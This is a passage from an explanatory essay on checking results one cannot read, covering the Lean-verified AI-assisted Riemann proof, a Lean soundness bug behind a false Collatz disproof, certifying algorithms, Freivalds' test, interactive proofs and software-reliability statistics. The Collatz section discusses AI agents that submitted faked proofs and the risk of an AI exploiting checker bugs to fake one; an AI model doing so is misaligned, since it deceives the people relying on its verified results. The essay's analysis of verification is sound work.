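| lean4lean | Lean | each module separately | accepted all 175,187, five of them only after a rerun |

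The five modules had reached lean4lean's default step limit, and they passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. Both results look like ordinary software trouble, unlike a rejection of the proof, and Sutherland records no rejections.

Hindustan Times had expected the review to take weeks, but checking Alpöge's proof took a day because it was already written in Lean. By comparison, twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99 per cent" sure of it. According to Xataka, Hales then started a project in 2003 to have a computer check the proof. It took until 2014 and required translating the human proof into formal steps.

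### A checker with its own proof

Running more kernels reduces the risk from programming errors but does not protect against a flaw in Lean's logic. If someone could derive a contradiction from Lean's rules, every kernel that implements them correctly would accept the derivation. Con-leche and con-ron help with this because each has a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

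Before writing the checker con-leche, Breitner asked Claude for one that would justify every step it took in set theory, a simpler system (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). This earlier checker translated each Lean expression into a set. Whenever it concluded that an object had a certain type, it also had to prove that the object's set was a member of the type's set. A false statement became the empty set, so nothing could count as a proof of it. After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow to be practical. For con-leche, the proof is about the checker itself and covers everything it will ever accept, so nobody has to repeat the work for each new theorem.

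The guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. An inconsistency in set theory would also undermine most of the mathematics that people have checked by hand.

Relying on con-leche is also somewhat circular, because it is written in Lean, and people doubted Lean's checkers in the first place. But con-leche is fixed and far smaller than Alpöge's proof, and others can examine it with their own tools, which removes most of the circularity. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers against each other, uses an export of con-leche as a test case, and 27 of its 36 checkers accept it. Most of the rest run out of time or decline to check it.

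The Riemann hypothesis is proved. Alpöge's proof would fail to establish it only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time, Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis were wrong, or set theory were inconsistent. Understanding AI mentioned only the first possibility. The definition is short enough to read, and set theory has held up for a century.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The prize, unlike the verification, therefore depends on the social process that De Millo and colleagues described in 1979.

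### What its author does not yet understand

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Alpöge does not understand it either. He wrote in his note that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions one part of the surrounding mathematics, higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Alpöge based his account of the parts that Claude worked out on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense".

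He does know the starting point. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions, so he constructed a polynomial that is zero to high order at every solution, meaning that many of its derivatives are zero there as well. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros if a zero of order m counts m times. So if there are N solutions, then mN ≤ d, and N is at most d/m, a bound that gets stronger as m increases.

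Stepanov's method needs derivatives, but nobody can differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Each lift stands in for one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √X lifts to study the primes up to X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that the line giving this length should make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

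So mathematicians have an outline, but no account of why it works. They are still better off than an engineer with a pixelated amplifier, where no region of the metal has a separate function. A Lean proof is divided into lemmas, and a person can read each lemma's statement without reading its proof. A specialist could in principle find the few hundred statements that make up the main argument and treat the rest as routine. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo has already published a draft that explains the methods. Alpöge intends to write the proof up properly and expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps immediately.

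How much they will learn is uncertain. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. A readable proof might also come from Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been working on his own without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo describes his 940-page manuscript as far from ready.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

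In July 2026, four months before these events, Lean's official kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture. A week-old version of nanoda, the most widely used outside checker, also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug of its own.

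The disproof showed nothing about the Collatz conjecture, because a bug of this kind lets a file prove a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both P and not-P. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. But not-P means P is false, so Q must be true. Q could be the statement that the Collatz conjecture fails, that it holds, or that 2 + 2 = 5.

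The official kernel's bug was a missing check on one part of certain definitions. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because the larger program around the kernel makes the same check, so the file had to pass a definition directly to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, and Lean's logic was sound. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and new releases of Lean followed.

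Lean was not the only system with such problems. In March 2026 a search with Claude had found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. Georges Gonthier used it for his formal proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005. The discovery does not make the theorem doubtful, because a soundness bug affects only proofs that depend on it. Someone working honestly through a long argument is unlikely to stumble on the obscure combination of definitions that triggers such a bug. Rechecking an old proof with a repaired checker shows whether it depended on the bug.

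Breitner says few bugs of this kind had turned up in Lean before 2026. He thinks AI models became very good at finding bugs that year and also began to write enormous proofs, which made people wonder whether an AI told to prove a theorem might look for a bug instead. He calls this worry theoretical. He hasn't seen an AI do it without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way.

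This is reassuring about what has happened so far, but the worry is reasonable. Martínez and Sorensen's agents repeatedly submitted fakes. An AI that was under pressure to produce a proof and able to find soundness bugs would have both the motive and the means to fake one. A trick of a few lines would be easy to hide in a proof of 17 million lines. People are also more suspicious of a result that contradicts what they expect, such as a disproof of Collatz. Nearly every number theorist already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a fake proof of it would have met less resistance.

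This is why it matters which programs checked Alpöge's proof. The official kernel and nanoda both wrongly accepted the Collatz file, so if only those two had accepted Alpöge's proof, they could both have been wrong again. Nanoda has no formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, contrary to what ENTER.CO told its readers. Only con-leche and con-ron have that guarantee, and the bugs in the other two programs do not affect it.

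### Thirty-six checkers

After the July bugs, Lean's developers simplified the logic that a checker has to implement and encouraged people to write more checkers. In late November the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran, assembly language and TeX, a typesetting system. The site runs each checker on 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, because accepting an invalid proof does more harm than rejecting a valid one.

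The official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche rejects 94 and declines the other three. The Fortran checker accepts six of the 97. One invalid proof gets past six checkers, or four if versions of the same program are counted once. Separate authors can evidently make the same mistake, probably because they find the same part of the rules hard. A twentieth checker therefore adds much less than a second, but a checker with a soundness proof adds assurance that no number of unproved checkers can. A later section covers the mathematics of shared failures.

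Good results in the Arena are also a kind of test record. Its 97 invalid proofs cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. In June 2026, the official kernel could have got a perfect score on a suite that didn't include the Collatz trick.

There is a wager on whether a flawed proof will survive 48 hours of expert attention. Its terms sensibly cover the whole process of checking rather than any single kernel, so a soundness bug that someone finds and repairs in an afternoon would not decide it. But expert attention is scarce. The Riemann hypothesis got dozens of volunteers, a dedicated machine at MIT and a newly written verified checker because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In many cases, including OpenAI's October papers, nobody had systematically run even Buzzard's tests by mid-November. A flawed proof of a minor theorem could last for years without affecting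 the wager because it never got 48 hours of expert attention.

### Tymoczko and the computer as witness

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof that no one can read gives mathematical knowledge. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which would have to occur in any smallest map that needed five colours. A computer then showed that such a map could not contain any of these arrangements, so it cannot exist. The calculation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check it by hand.

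Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he wrote, proofs had been convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole proof and see that it holds. No one can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's argument. People accept that part because they believe that the machine worked properly and the program did what it should, and their evidence for both comes from experience. Tymoczko concluded that the computer run is a kind of experiment. He accepted the theorem, but he thought mathematicians knew it *a posteriori* (partly from observation), as physicists know a law of nature.

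Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a brilliant mathematician in an imagined community on Mars. At first Simon proves theorems in the usual way. Later he announces results whose justification is too long for anyone else to follow, and his colleagues, who have never caught him in an error, begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. To Tymoczko, "by computer" has the same logical form as "Simon says". The difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable, and this evidence is empirical.

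In 2026 Claude resembles Simon much more closely than Appel and Haken's program did, because it works out steps that its co-author cannot follow. But other programs can check what Claude produced, using rules that anyone can look up and implement, so no one has to write "Claude says" in a proof. Readers have to trust a very simple checker instead of Claude. Tymoczko would still consider this an appeal to a machine, but it is a large improvement for anyone deciding whether to believe the theorem, because people can understand and test a checker, and can even prove it sound.

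Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He agreed that people use their senses to read a computer's output, but denied that this makes their knowledge empirical. In outline, he argued that someone working through a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps, but doesn't gather evidence that her memory is reliable and add that as a premise. If she did, any proof too long to hold in mind at once would be empirical. Memory preserves the earlier steps, and her reasons for the conclusion are still mathematical. Burge thought communication works similarly. A person may accept a message she understands unless she has a reason for doubt, because an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source. He applied the same default to computers that people have built to carry out reasoning. On this view, someone can know the four-colour theorem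 *a priori* without checking the computer's work.

An *a priori* justification, in Burge's sense, is independent of experience but need not be certain. It can be mistaken, and experience can give someone a reason to withdraw it. Computer errors are therefore no more an objection to his view than the errors people make in proofs on paper, such as Kempe's.

But the events of 2026 make Burge's default hard to use. It applies only where there is no reason for doubt, and since July anyone who follows Lean has had a reason. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the kernel's result by comparing files byte by byte and having dozens of people repeat the build, as experimenters do to guard against a faulty instrument. Their confidence that the checkers ran correctly is empirical, as Tymoczko would have predicted. He was less convincing in claiming that computers had introduced this kind of confidence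 into mathematics. The 99 per cent confidence, after four years, that twelve referees had read the Kepler proof correctly was also empirical.

### Knowing that and knowing why

Most people who know that Fermat's last theorem is true have never read a proof of it. They rely on number theorists, some of whom have understood the whole proof. Nobody yet has that understanding of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone might object that there is then nothing to pass on, as with a rumour that has no original witness.

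Contrary to the objection, people can learn that a theorem is true from a source that does not understand the proof. They need only that whoever or whatever checked the proof would have caught an error. Referees often catch errors because they understand the argument, and with human proofs there has rarely been another way. A sound checker detects every false step without understanding any of them. If anything, it is more reliable than a referee at this, because its accuracy does not drop by page 9,000 and it does not skip calculations that look routine. A person who knows how the hypothesis was checked therefore knows that it is true and can give good reasons for believing it, though none of those reasons explains why the zeros lie where they do.

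In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science. For this, it is enough to know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Large parts of number theory depend on a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Alpöge's files also prove this version for the members of the family called Dirichlet L-functions. If a theorem assumes only the Dirichlet case, mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading Alpöge's code.

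The files leave out many other L-functions, and the checkers' verdict does not show which parts of the argument would still work for them. Alpöge expects the method to extend further with more time. To find out whether it does, someone will have to either ask Claude for another proof that nobody can read or learn why the chain of lifts works.

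## Checking each result without trusting its maker

Some results come with evidence short enough for one person to check, no matter how anyone found them. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, by a method that revealed none of its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented two:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Cole had searched for the factors for years, but anyone can multiply them on paper in a few minutes. The factors are a *certificate*, extra output that lets others check a result without knowing where it came from.

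Logic puzzles often have certificates too. For example, a puzzle might have three yes-or-no unknowns, p, q and r, and the conditions "p or q", "not p, or r" and "not q, or not r". The assignment p = yes, q = no, r = yes meets all three. With 300 unknowns there are about 10^90 possible assignments, so finding one that works can be very hard, but checking it still takes one pass through the conditions. If no assignment works, there may be no short certificate to show that, because nobody knows a kind that exists for every unsolvable puzzle.

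### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first, so two different inputs can never share an output.

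Writing u for 1 + xy, Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these points, xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2. The three outputs are then

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

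The determinant takes longer, but it is routine algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the whole check "an extremely quick verification". He thought brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had a machine-checked version dated 20 July. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the discovery to 19 July.

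The explanation came afterwards. Gao credits Speyer with a geometric one on 23 July. In Tao's version, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. Tao still calls one step a miracle because he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space, but the disproof of the conjecture doesn't depend on having that reason.

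Expert checking had failed earlier on the same conjecture. In a message that Agol (2004) forwarded as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, the algebraist Mel Hochster announced that a colleague had proved the two-dimensional case. Hochster had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and wrote, "It is correct." The proof turned out to be flawed, and the two-dimensional case is still open. Hochster was an expert and knew that at least five published proofs had already failed. Alpöge's readers only had to do some algebra, but Hochster had to follow a long argument in which any step could be wrong.

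### Certifying algorithms

In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) and a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. Their software library, LEDA, had reported that no such drawing existed. The algorithm was well known and correct, but their implementation had a bug that took them some days to find. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how the two then decided that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check.

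If a graph can be drawn without crossings, the new program justifies its answer by outputting the drawing. For any other graph, it outputs one of two patterns found inside the graph: five points all connected to each other, or three points each connected to the same three others. A short proof shows that neither pattern can be drawn without crossings, so the user only needs to confirm that the pattern is in her graph. She can do this without knowing the much harder theorem that every graph of this kind contains one of the two patterns.

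A *certifying algorithm* is one that produces a certificate with every output. The ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, becomes certifying with a small change. For 252 and 198, it outputs 18 along with the multipliers 4 and −5. The user checks that 18 divides both numbers and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

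With certificates, a program is tested each time someone uses it, on the input they give it. If a hidden trigger made the program output a wrong divisor, no valid certificate for that output could exist, so the check would fail. The maker could keep the program secret and publish only the checker, as Mehlhorn suggests in his slides *Certifying Algorithms*. Checkers are also simple enough for people to prove correct. Rizkallah reports such proofs for checkers from LEDA in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*.

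But a failed check leaves the user without an answer. A mathematician can wait for a better answer, while a pilot whose flight computer has just rejected its own output needs a backup.

McConnell and colleagues think only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks, and know of more than a hundred of them. They also prove that every deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense. But the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, so it can't be used to check an opaque program that hasn't already been proved correct.

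Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan studied how to check ordinary programs, which output an answer without a certificate. Their checker receives a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs of its choice. With high probability, it must report a bug if the program's answer on the original input is wrong, and accept if the program is right on every input. Such checkers usually make random choices to compensate for the lack of a certificate.

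### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a randomized way to check matrix multiplication. Suppose someone supplies matrices A, B and C and claims that AB = C. The checker creates a vector r by tossing a coin to set each entry to 0 or 1, then compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million steps because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Multiplying A by B with the textbook method would take a billion multiplications.

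Here is the test on a small example. Let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. If both coins give 1, then Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15). Multiplying by A gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). But Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. There are only four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
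|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

The wrong C passes with probability exactly 1/2. No wrong C of any size can do better. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in row j and column k. The checker accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry j of Dr is

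d × r_k + (terms that depend on the other coins).

Whatever the other coins show, changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each round therefore detects the error at least half the time. With fresh coins each time, a wrong C passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576. For the large matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, far fewer than a billion.

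This probability depends only on the checker's random choices, not on who made C, what mistakes they tend to make, or whether they were trying to cheat. KernelBench's random inputs gave no such guarantee, because the chance of catching a faulty program depended on where it failed. In Freivalds' test, A and B are the matrices the user cares about, and the same bound applies to every possible error.

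The coins must be fair, and the checker must toss them after receiving C. Someone who knew r beforehand could choose a wrong C that agrees with AB on that one vector. The arithmetic must also be exact. On a graphics processor that rounds its results, even an honestly computed product can fail the check, and allowing a tolerance brings back the problems that Martínez and Sorensen found.

The one in a million is the probability that a wrong C passes, which people easily confuse with the probability that a C that has passed is wrong. If a supplier sends only wrong products, every one that passes is wrong. To get the second probability, the user needs an estimate of how often the supplier makes mistakes, which the coins don't provide.

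### Why spot checks are weaker

Random checking works this well only because a single wrong entry in C affects half of the possible vectors. Most errors don't spread like this. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a conference schedule that violates one of its 100 requirements. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the conflict. If she carries out only 90 per cent of her checks correctly, she needs 332 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5 per cent. Checking all 100 requirements once, with some care, would be easier.

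Written proofs can also be put in a form that allows random checks, as Freivalds' matrices do. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the PCP theorem, which shows that anyone can convert a proof into a somewhat longer one that a reader checks by looking at a few randomly chosen bits. Roughly, the conversion spreads any error across the whole text. It only works for proofs in an exact formal language, so it can't help with requirements of the conference schedule that are hard to formalize, such as whether a talk is too early for its speaker.

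Zhang and colleagues also ask what happens when a fallible person runs Freivalds' test. More rounds catch more wrong products, but they also give the person more chances to wrongly reject a correct one. With their assumed error rates and a fixed amount of effort, five rounds met both their targets, while four were too few and six too many. The exact number means little because the rates are invented for the example, but the bound of 1/2^20 does assume that the checker makes no mistakes.

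### Is it a proof?

Some tests for prime numbers work like Freivalds' test. A hundred rounds can cut a composite number's chance of passing to less than one in 10^30. Referees miss mistakes in long proofs far more often than that, yet mathematicians would still not accept a passed test as proof that a number is prime. In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis argued that the goal of gaining knowledge gives them no good reason to refuse.

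Neither certainty nor understanding is an adequate reason. An error in an ordinary proof can go unnoticed for years, as Kempe's did, and mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem although the computer's part of the proof explains very little.

Kenny Easwaran gave what is probably the best answer in 2009. He argued that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, meaning that an expert should become convinced just by going through the written steps, without trusting the author. A written record of 20 rounds of Freivalds' test fails this requirement. The author could have tossed coins until 20 vectors in a row passed, then left out the failures, and the record would look the same as an honest one. For the wrong C above, the author could write down the vector (1, 0) 20 times.

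This is a decent reason for journals to insist on proofs. It is a much weaker reason for someone deciding whether to use C, because she can toss her own coins and doesn't have to trust an author. After 100 rounds, she should worry more about a fault in her computer than about bad luck. Fallis was right that evidence like this can give knowledge.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test, the checker needs nothing from the maker except C. For some claims, the checker, or *verifier*, has to ask the maker, or *prover*, questions. An interactive proof is a set of rules for such a conversation. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has little computing power but can make random choices.

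A standard example concerns two graphs, G and H, each with 1,000 points. They are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If they are, a relabelling is a certificate. If they aren't, a direct proof would seem to require ruling out all 1,000! relabellings, a number with more than 2,500 digits, as *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* points out. The prover can avoid this as follows:

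1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. She relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell her which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and she accepts only if every answer is right.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. The chance of 20 correct guesses is again about one in a million. The verifier ends up convinced that the graphs differ but may not know where. According to a research-grant abstract on Grantome, the same procedure can check a program that has answered "not isomorphic", with the program acting as the prover.

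A learned model's accuracy is usually an average, so a student who knows that a model gets 90 per cent of algebra questions right still doesn't know whether to believe its answer to her question. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues (2024) address this with interactive proofs. They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct. The verifier must be *sound*, which means that for every question, its chance of accepting any wrong answer is below a stated limit. This limit holds for every possible prover, so users don't need to know anything about the model to rely on it.

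They tried the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small network of 6.3 million parameters and the same certificate as in the example with 252 and 198. When they trained the network only to answer, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time but gave no proofs. When they also trained it on examples of proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3 per cent of the test questions. Adding intermediate steps to the training raised this to 96 per cent.

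The network whose proofs passed 96 per cent of the time is arguably the more useful one, although its answers were right slightly less often, at 98.6 per cent. This verifier never accepts a wrong divisor, so the user knows which answers to rely on, though she has to discard a few correct ones whose proofs failed. The main limitation is that a person has to write a verifier for each kind of question, and nobody knows how to do that for most of what people ask AI systems.

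Other protocols for learned models prove different things. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions "proofs of inference", which show that an output really came from a particular model. A customer could use one to check that a company ran the model she paid for and not a cheaper one, but it wouldn't show that the output is correct. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) looks for ways to check the result of training with far fewer resources than training again would take.

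*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert. One example is a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. Earlier researchers had proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, but that requires the two to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. Chen and colleagues need only one prover, provided that the overall result would stay the same if a small fraction of the expert's judgements changed. The verifier can then check a small sample of those judgements. Without a condition like this, a sample could miss the one bad clause that ruins a contract, so the verifier might have to check every passage. Earlier work had proved that no interactive proof can handle all computations that consult an outside source.

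Short proofs that a computer ran a program correctly are already widely used. In 2026, some of their verifiers turned out to have soundness flaws, as Lean's kernel did. The mathematical bound on the chance of accepting a false proof holds only if the verifier follows the protocol correctly.

### Claims without a short certificate

An input that causes a failure is a certificate that the design is faulty, but there is usually no certificate that a design never fails. The 64-bit adder was an exception. A program that fails on one input in a billion will pass a million random tests 99.9 per cent of the time. Freivalds' vectors reveal a wrong matrix entry in half of all tests, but nobody has a general method for making an opaque program's rare failures that easy to detect.

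A laboratory can measure a pixelated amplifier's efficiency today, but whether its solder joints will survive ten years on a mast depends on future heat and vibration. Engineers can speed up the board's ageing in an oven, but they then have to assume that a month in the oven does the same damage as years outdoors, and randomized checks can't support that assumption.

Suppose an AI system designs a drug. A chemist can confirm that she has made the right molecule and measure how tightly it binds to its target. But the drug's effect on a patient also depends on his liver, his other medicines and much that nobody has measured. No extra output from the AI system could establish that effect in advance, so doctors have to give the drug to people and count how many get better and how many are harmed.

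## How much reliability a run of successes supports

When people can neither prove a design correct nor check its results one at a time, they can still count how often it works. Suppose someone tests an opaque program 10,000 times and it never fails. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) may be zero, but it may also be 1 in 20,000, because a program with that pfd would pass all 10,000 tests about 61 per cent of the time. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 is hardly credible, because the chance of passing them all would then be about 1 in 22,000.

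### Three divided by p

With a pfd of p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p for which this chance is below 0.05, and say with "95 per cent confidence" that the true value is lower. That requires

(1 − p)^n < 0.05, or n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests. Conversely, n tests without a failure support a pfd of at most 3/n, which is 3 in 10,000 for the program above. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

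| Claim about the pfd | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

A tester who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs about 4.74/p tests to be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than p. For a pfd of 1 in 10,000, that is about 47,400 tests.

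A finished program either contains a fault or doesn't, but it can still have a probability of failure because its future inputs are uncertain, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when that input will next occur. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the probability that an input in real use is one the program gets wrong.

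The 95 per cent means that if the pfd were 1 in 10,000 or worse, at most 5 per cent of runs of 29,956 tests would end without a failure. As with Freivalds' test, the chance that a program that has passed is bad also depends on its supplier. Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 programs, of which 900 have a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 pass by luck, and all of the 100 pass because they never fail. Of the 145 programs that pass, 31 per cent don't meet the claim. The next section covers possible sources for an estimate of a supplier's usual quality.

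### A billion hours

The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. This limit is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

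By the 3/p rule, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 10^-9 per hour requires 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. The one-in-ten figure implies that the whole fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 10^8 hours in its 30 years. Even if the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, it would have only about a thirtieth of the hours needed.

The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the case in detail in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so its chance of error on each must be below 2.78 × 10^-15. If the program only just met this requirement, a tester running one copy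 would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

They also considered extrapolating from the improvement as developers fixed faults, instead of waiting. In one experiment a program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first fix, 11 per cent after the second and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Both figures assume that the trend over the first six fixes would hold for another 17.

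Testing generally yields smaller gains the longer it continues. Littlewood and Strigini report that, for one military-style command and control program, increasing total testing time nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, raised the estimated average time to the next failure less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

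Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that run slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test it on an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight control, and they didn't think it would help much in practice, because programs that act rarely tend to do more work each time.

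### Even odds

Someone about to board an aircraft may care more about whether the software will fail in the next few hours than about an upper limit on the pfd. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the probability that a program that has run for T hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing. If the program fails at a rate of λ per hour, this probability is e^(−λt). Because λ is unknown, they averaged e^(−λt) over all possible rates, giving more weight to rates that fit the failure-free record better.

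An observer who begins with almost no idea of λ might treat all rates alike. After T clean hours, her weight for each rate is T e^(−λT), and the average of e^(−λt) comes out as

T / (T + t).

When t equals T, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving another ten is 99 per cent, and its chance of surviving another million is 1 in 1,001. To get even odds that the program will survive another 10^9 hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for 10^9 hours without failure.

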